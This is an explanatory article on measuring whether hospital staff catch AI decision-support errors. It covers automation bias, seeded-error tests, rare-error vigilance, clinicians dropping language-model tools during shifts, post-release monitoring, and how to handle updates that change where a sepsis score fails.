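In this invented example, the disclaimer made people less likely to abandon a right answer when the system was wrong, but also less likely to correct a wrong answer when the system was right. The label halved the number of right answers people abandoned and barely changed how often they corrected wrong ones, which is what a good explanation should do. A hospital that measured only abandoned right answers would have thought the disclaimer nearly as good as the label.

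Writing down a first answer may make people more independent than they are on the ward, where the score is already on the screen when they open the chart. If the hospital can recruit enough people, another group should see the score from the start. Nobody can calculate the two rates for that group, but if it does much worse on the eight wrong scores, the main test overestimates how well operators catch errors.

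### Why a trust questionnaire is no substitute

Asking operators how far they trust the system doesn't show whether they will catch its errors, though it is much quicker than testing them. Suppose two nurses both rate their trust at five out of seven. One accepts every output, while the other accepts most of them but examines every patient on drugs that suppress the immune system. Only the second nurse is likely to catch the score's most dangerous misses.

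Changes in trust aren't much more informative. Cabrera's participants could become more accurate without a significant change in trust, and Reichenbach's students kept checking their aid even as their trust in it returned.

People may also be unaware of their mistakes. The FDA warns that a user can make several errors in a test and afterwards have no complaints and remember none of them. It therefore recommends interviews in addition to observation and doesn't accept them as a replacement.

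Interviews are still useful for finding out why someone missed an error. A nurse who accepted a false "no warning" may not have seen the label, may have forgotten it, or may have thought it didn't apply to this patient, and each cause needs a different remedy. The questions should be open and neutral. "What would you do if a patient on chemotherapy had a fast pulse and no warning?" tests understanding, but "You know that the score can miss these patients, don't you?" gives the answer away.

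### How little a perfect result proves

Suppose 15 nurses each encounter two seeded errors and catch all 30. If nurses generally missed 10% of such errors, the chance of a perfect result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. If they missed 5%, it would be 21%. The test makes a miss rate much above 10% unlikely but can't rule out one a little below that. On a ward with one wrong output a day, nurses who missed 10% would let through about three errors a month.

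If operators catch all n errors, the true miss rate could still be as high as roughly 3/n. It could be even higher if the errors are all alike or a few people gave most of the answers, because 30 answers from two unusually careful nurses are weak evidence of how well their colleagues would do.

The FDA's minimum of 15 participants suits a different purpose, finding problems with a design. A confusing message that would mislead one user in ten has a 79% chance of misleading at least one of 15 participants. For a problem that affects 3% of users, the chance is only 37%.

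Comparing two explanations takes more people than finding a confusing message. If a new explanation cuts the share of right answers that operators abandon after wrong advice from 40% to 20%, a hospital needs about 80 cases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Only cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong count. The Hillside test has 110 such cases, but they come from only 20 people, and answers from the same person tend to be alike, so recruiting more people would be wise. A small hospital could pool its results with others that use the same system.

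### When errors are rare

Test designers usually include many errors, because otherwise they would learn very little from each participant. Dratsch's team made 12 of 40 suggestions wrong, and Qazi's team put errors into three of six cases. If a real system is wrong once in 50 outputs, a test with eight errors at that rate would need 400 cases per person, which would take more than 13 hours at two minutes each.

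People are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage search in which misses quadrupled when the share of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. The same seems to happen to specialists at work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of 14 radiologists at a US hospital. They spread the images over nine months, so that only about 1% of mammograms showed cancer. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 in a single session of about three hours.

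| | Routine work, about 1% with cancer | Test session, 50% with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Healthy cases wrongly flagged | 20% | 27% (difference not significant) |

Of the 15 cancers missed in routine work, all six radiologists in the test session found the same 7, and at least one of them found each of the other 8. These cancers were clearly visible to somebody who expected to see cancer. The comparison isn't perfect, because the radiologists also knew they were being tested. Evans and colleagues argue that this is unlikely to explain the result, since people should try harder when they think a real patient is involved.

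The radiologists were looking for cancers rather than a computer's mistakes, so we can only infer that rare system errors are also harder to catch. The inference is reasonable, because an operator who has accepted 200 correct outputs in a row has little reason to search the next one for a flaw. The length of the run of correct diagnoses made no significant difference in Reichenbach's experiment, but the longest run was only 20, far fewer than an operator would see in a few months on a ward.

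A hospital should therefore treat the miss rate from a test with many errors as a lower limit on the miss rate in practice. The difference in miss rates between two explanations is probably more trustworthy than either rate alone, as long as both groups saw the same number of errors.

Hospitals could also test operators during ordinary work. Airport security systems insert images of guns or explosives into X-ray images of travellers' bags and alert screeners straight away when they have spotted a fake. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could use their similar method for quality checks. Their radiologists had agreed to take part, the inserted patients had invented names, and a message identified the case as a test if a radiologist tried to file an abnormal report. A hospital could insert old mammograms with a wrong AI result attached, but it must never attach a false result to a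 real patient. The method won't work for a sepsis score, because the nurse would have no patient to examine.

Test cases may also make people more vigilant. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T among Ls, where only one display in ten had a T. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays with a T and pointed out the letter after each answer. In a further experiment with two targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often it appeared in the extra displays. Test cases in a hospital would therefore probably need to include both misses and false alarms, like the cases used in training.

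Inserting test cases may not help in a clinic. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that it did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one of seven earlier attempts to help people find rare targets succeeded. That attempt used bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. If inserted cases do make staff more alert, the hospital gains a safety measure, but its test results will no longer show how staff perform without them.

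### Pathologists and a ten-second countdown

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of measure matters. In the experiment, 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. They first worked without AI, then judged the same images at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. In each round, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images.

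The AI's errors were real. The researchers had trained it on one set of breast-cancer images, and it did worse on images from other sources, as a commercial product might in a new hospital.

The experts' average error fell from about 14 percentage points to 12 with the AI's help. But some genetic tests need a minimum share of tumour cells in the sample, so Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate was on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one common method. Experts switched sides to agree with the AI 67 times, going from wrong to right in 29 cases and from right to wrong in 38. By this measure, the AI's influence did slightly more harm than good, which the average error alone would not have shown.

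Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of 7%, which is 38 of all 560 assessments made with AI. The 20% in the Hillside example counts only cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong. Calculated the way Rosbach and colleagues did, the Hillside rate would be 22 out of 400, or 5.5%. Conversely, if the AI in their study had been on the wrong side of 25% for 5 of the 20 images, the experts would have followed its wrong advice in at least 38 of 140 assessments (27%). Anyone comparing published rates of automation bias needs to check what the researchers divided by.

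Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 26% one day could easily estimate 24% two weeks later. Having some of the experts do the second round without AI would have shown how often this happens.

Time pressure didn't change the number of right answers abandoned, which was 19 with the countdown and 19 without. In those cases the average error was 28 percentage points under time pressure and 19 otherwise, but the errors varied so much that this could be chance. There is better evidence that the experts leaned on the AI more when they were hurried. For answers that are numbers, researchers often measure this by the weight of advice:

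weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

An expert who first says 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues used a variant that always lies between 0 and 1. It averaged 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it, a small but statistically significant rise. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. The measure doesn't show whether moving towards the AI was a good idea, so it can't replace the two rates.

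A test for a busy department should include time pressure, preferably from a queue of patients. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that pathologists normally hurry because they have many cases, not because of a countdown.

### Errors that survived into discharge summaries

A trial in a children's emergency department shows which errors clinicians catch in real work. *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) reports that researchers randomly assigned 153 children to a discharge document built from standard templates or one drafted by a language model. Clinicians then reviewed the drafts. The analysis covered 117 children, 58 of them with AI drafts.

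| Error in the AI drafts | Number | Clinicians corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Statement without support in the record | 22 | 18 (82%) |
| Abbreviation expanded wrongly | 22 | 6 (27%) |

The numbers are small, but chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap this wide. A clinician who has just seen the child will probably notice a symptom that the child never had. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to spot because the reader expects a medical term there, and the wrong one may look plausible. "MS", for instance, can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve.

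Reviewers rated none of the discrepancies in the final records as seriously consequential, but with only 58 AI drafts, the true rate of serious errors could still be about 5%.

Clinicians edited 48 of the 58 drafts, but Yesil points out that this count doesn't measure the errors they missed, and recommends comparing the unedited drafts with the final records. A hospital that did this could give its staff a better instruction than "check the draft", such as "check every expanded abbreviation against the notes". Stopping the software from expanding abbreviations would be better still.

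### A system that physicians stopped opening

A short test also can't show whether operators will keep using a system. *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a four-week study of SHAKED, a decision-support system built from several language models, in a large emergency department. The study followed 1,138 patients in two units, one of which had the system. Experts judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but physicians' use of the system fell from 68% to 30% over the study.

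Use also fell during each shift. The odds that a physician would open the system fell by 28% with each additional hour at work. A physician with a 60% chance of opening it at the start of a shift would have about a 29% chance four hours later. Yesil attributes this to fatigue, which is plausible, but the figures alone don't exclude other causes, such as a growing queue of patients.

Even a perfect explanation on SHAKED's screen can't help a physician who never opens the system. Physicians were more likely to use SHAKED for radiology consultations, so they may have been saving it for the cases where it helped most. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units, which gives no sign that those without the system were losing much. An evaluation that tests only rested volunteers in the morning will still miss cases where physicians don't open the system, so some sessions should take place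 at the end of a shift.

Use doesn't always decline. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that clinicians at 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya used a similar tool in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations over three months. Use rose in nearly all the clinics, though in the last month it still ranged from about 40% to 80%. The differences between clinics suggest that local working conditions affect use a great deal, and a hospital can't assume that its staff will behave like those in a published study.

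### Monitoring after release

Once a system is in use, its log can record how often operators open it and how often they accept or override its output. These counts are easy to collect but hard to interpret. If overrides fall from 60% to 40%, operators may have learned when to trust the system, or they may have stopped checking its output.

To find out whether staff catch the errors, somebody has to check whether the warnings were right. Each month, a reviewer at Hillside could read the charts for 30 random warnings that staff acted on and 30 that they overrode. If 8 of the 30 overridden warnings were right in one month and 15 in the next, staff have probably begun to dismiss warnings too readily, or an update has improved the warnings and nobody told them.

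Neither sample includes misses, and reading random charts of patients without a warning would be a slow way to find them. Only about 1.7% of those patients have sepsis, so 30 charts would usually contain at most one case. A quicker way is to start with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, pick out those who had no warning, and check when staff first suspected it. If staff recognise sepsis much later in these patients than they did before the score was introduced, they may be taking the lack of a warning as reassurance.

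### When a more accurate update does harm

An update can make operators' knowledge of a system's errors out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a physician who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then raises its accuracy from 95% to 98%, but she doesn't know that the new version makes errors on elderly patients.

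Bansal and colleagues tested this in their game with Marvin, the assembly-line AI. Marvin was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds, then an update raised its accuracy to 85% for the next 75. Some workers got an update that only removed errors. If Marvin had failed on blue squares, for instance, it might now fail only on small blue squares. These workers' scores improved. Others got an update that introduced errors on objects Marvin had previously judged correctly. They did worse than workers who had no update, because they had to relearn when to trust Marvin.

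Suppose, for example, that a hospital's score is wrong for the 100 patients in every 1,000 who have just had surgery, and right for everyone else. Staff know this, so they ignore the score for surgical patients and judge 80 of the 100 correctly on their own. A new version is right for all surgical patients but wrong for 60 patients on kidney dialysis.

| | Old version | New version, old habits | New version, after staff learn of the change |
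|---|---|---|---|
| Score right | 900 | 940 | 940 |
| Staff right: 100 surgical patients | 80 | 80 | 100 |
| Staff right: 60 dialysis patients | 60 | 0 | 48 |
| Staff right: 840 other patients | 840 | 840 | 840 |
| Staff right in total | 980 | 920 | 988 |

The score improves by 40 patients, but staff who keep their old habits make 60 more mistakes. Once they know about the change, they do better than they did before it. The example is extreme because real staff would notice some of the errors on dialysis patients, and few systems fail on every patient in a group.

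Bansal and colleagues measure this risk with a compatibility score:

compatibility = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version gets right.

In the example, the new version gets 840 of the old version's 900 correct cases right, or 93%. This share can be much lower. Bansal and colleagues trained a simple model to predict deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. Its AUC rose from 0.68 to 0.77, but the new version got only 40% of the old version's correct cases right. Most updates to a commercial product are probably less drastic.

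Developers can reduce the problem during training. A model normally learns by minimising a penalty for its errors, and Bansal and colleagues add a further penalty for errors on cases that the old version got right:

total penalty = ordinary penalty + λ × penalty for new errors.

A larger λ makes the new version more compatible with the old one. In tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but beyond a certain point the loss grew. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the trade-off to each user. That could be awkward in a hospital, where a nurse and a physician might see different scores for the same patient.

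A hospital can't usually retrain a vendor's model, but before switching over it can run the old and new versions on the same few thousand past cases. It can then check whether the cases that only the new version gets wrong have something in common. If they do, operators need to hear about it before the update goes live.

### Telling operators and testing again

A notice about a newly found error should reach everyone who uses the system, including night staff and temporary staff, and should be short enough to read between patients. For the dialysis problem, it might read:

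> SEPSIS SCORE: CHANGE FROM MONDAY 7 DECEMBER
>
> In dialysis patients, the new version often misses sepsis. Assess them as if there were no score.
>
> In patients just out of surgery, the score is now much more reliable. You no longer need to ignore it.

Without the last part, staff would keep ignoring correct output for surgical patients. It is easy to forget because people rarely think of an improvement as a hazard. If the hospital finds an error only after it has affected patients, the notice should also state when the problem began and who is reviewing the earlier cases. The label needs the same changes on the same day.

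Staff can open the notice without understanding it, so a week later somebody could ask ten nurses what they would do about a feverish dialysis patient if the system gave no warning. If three would wait for the score, the notice hasn't worked well enough.

A large change calls for a new seeded-error test. The FDA allows manufacturers to limit a retest to the tasks that a modification affects, and a hospital can do the same. In this case the test should include dialysis patients whose sepsis the new version misses and surgical patients it scores correctly, because staff have to learn one rule and unlearn another. It should also include a few ordinary patients, to check whether the notice has made staff doubt the score for everyone.
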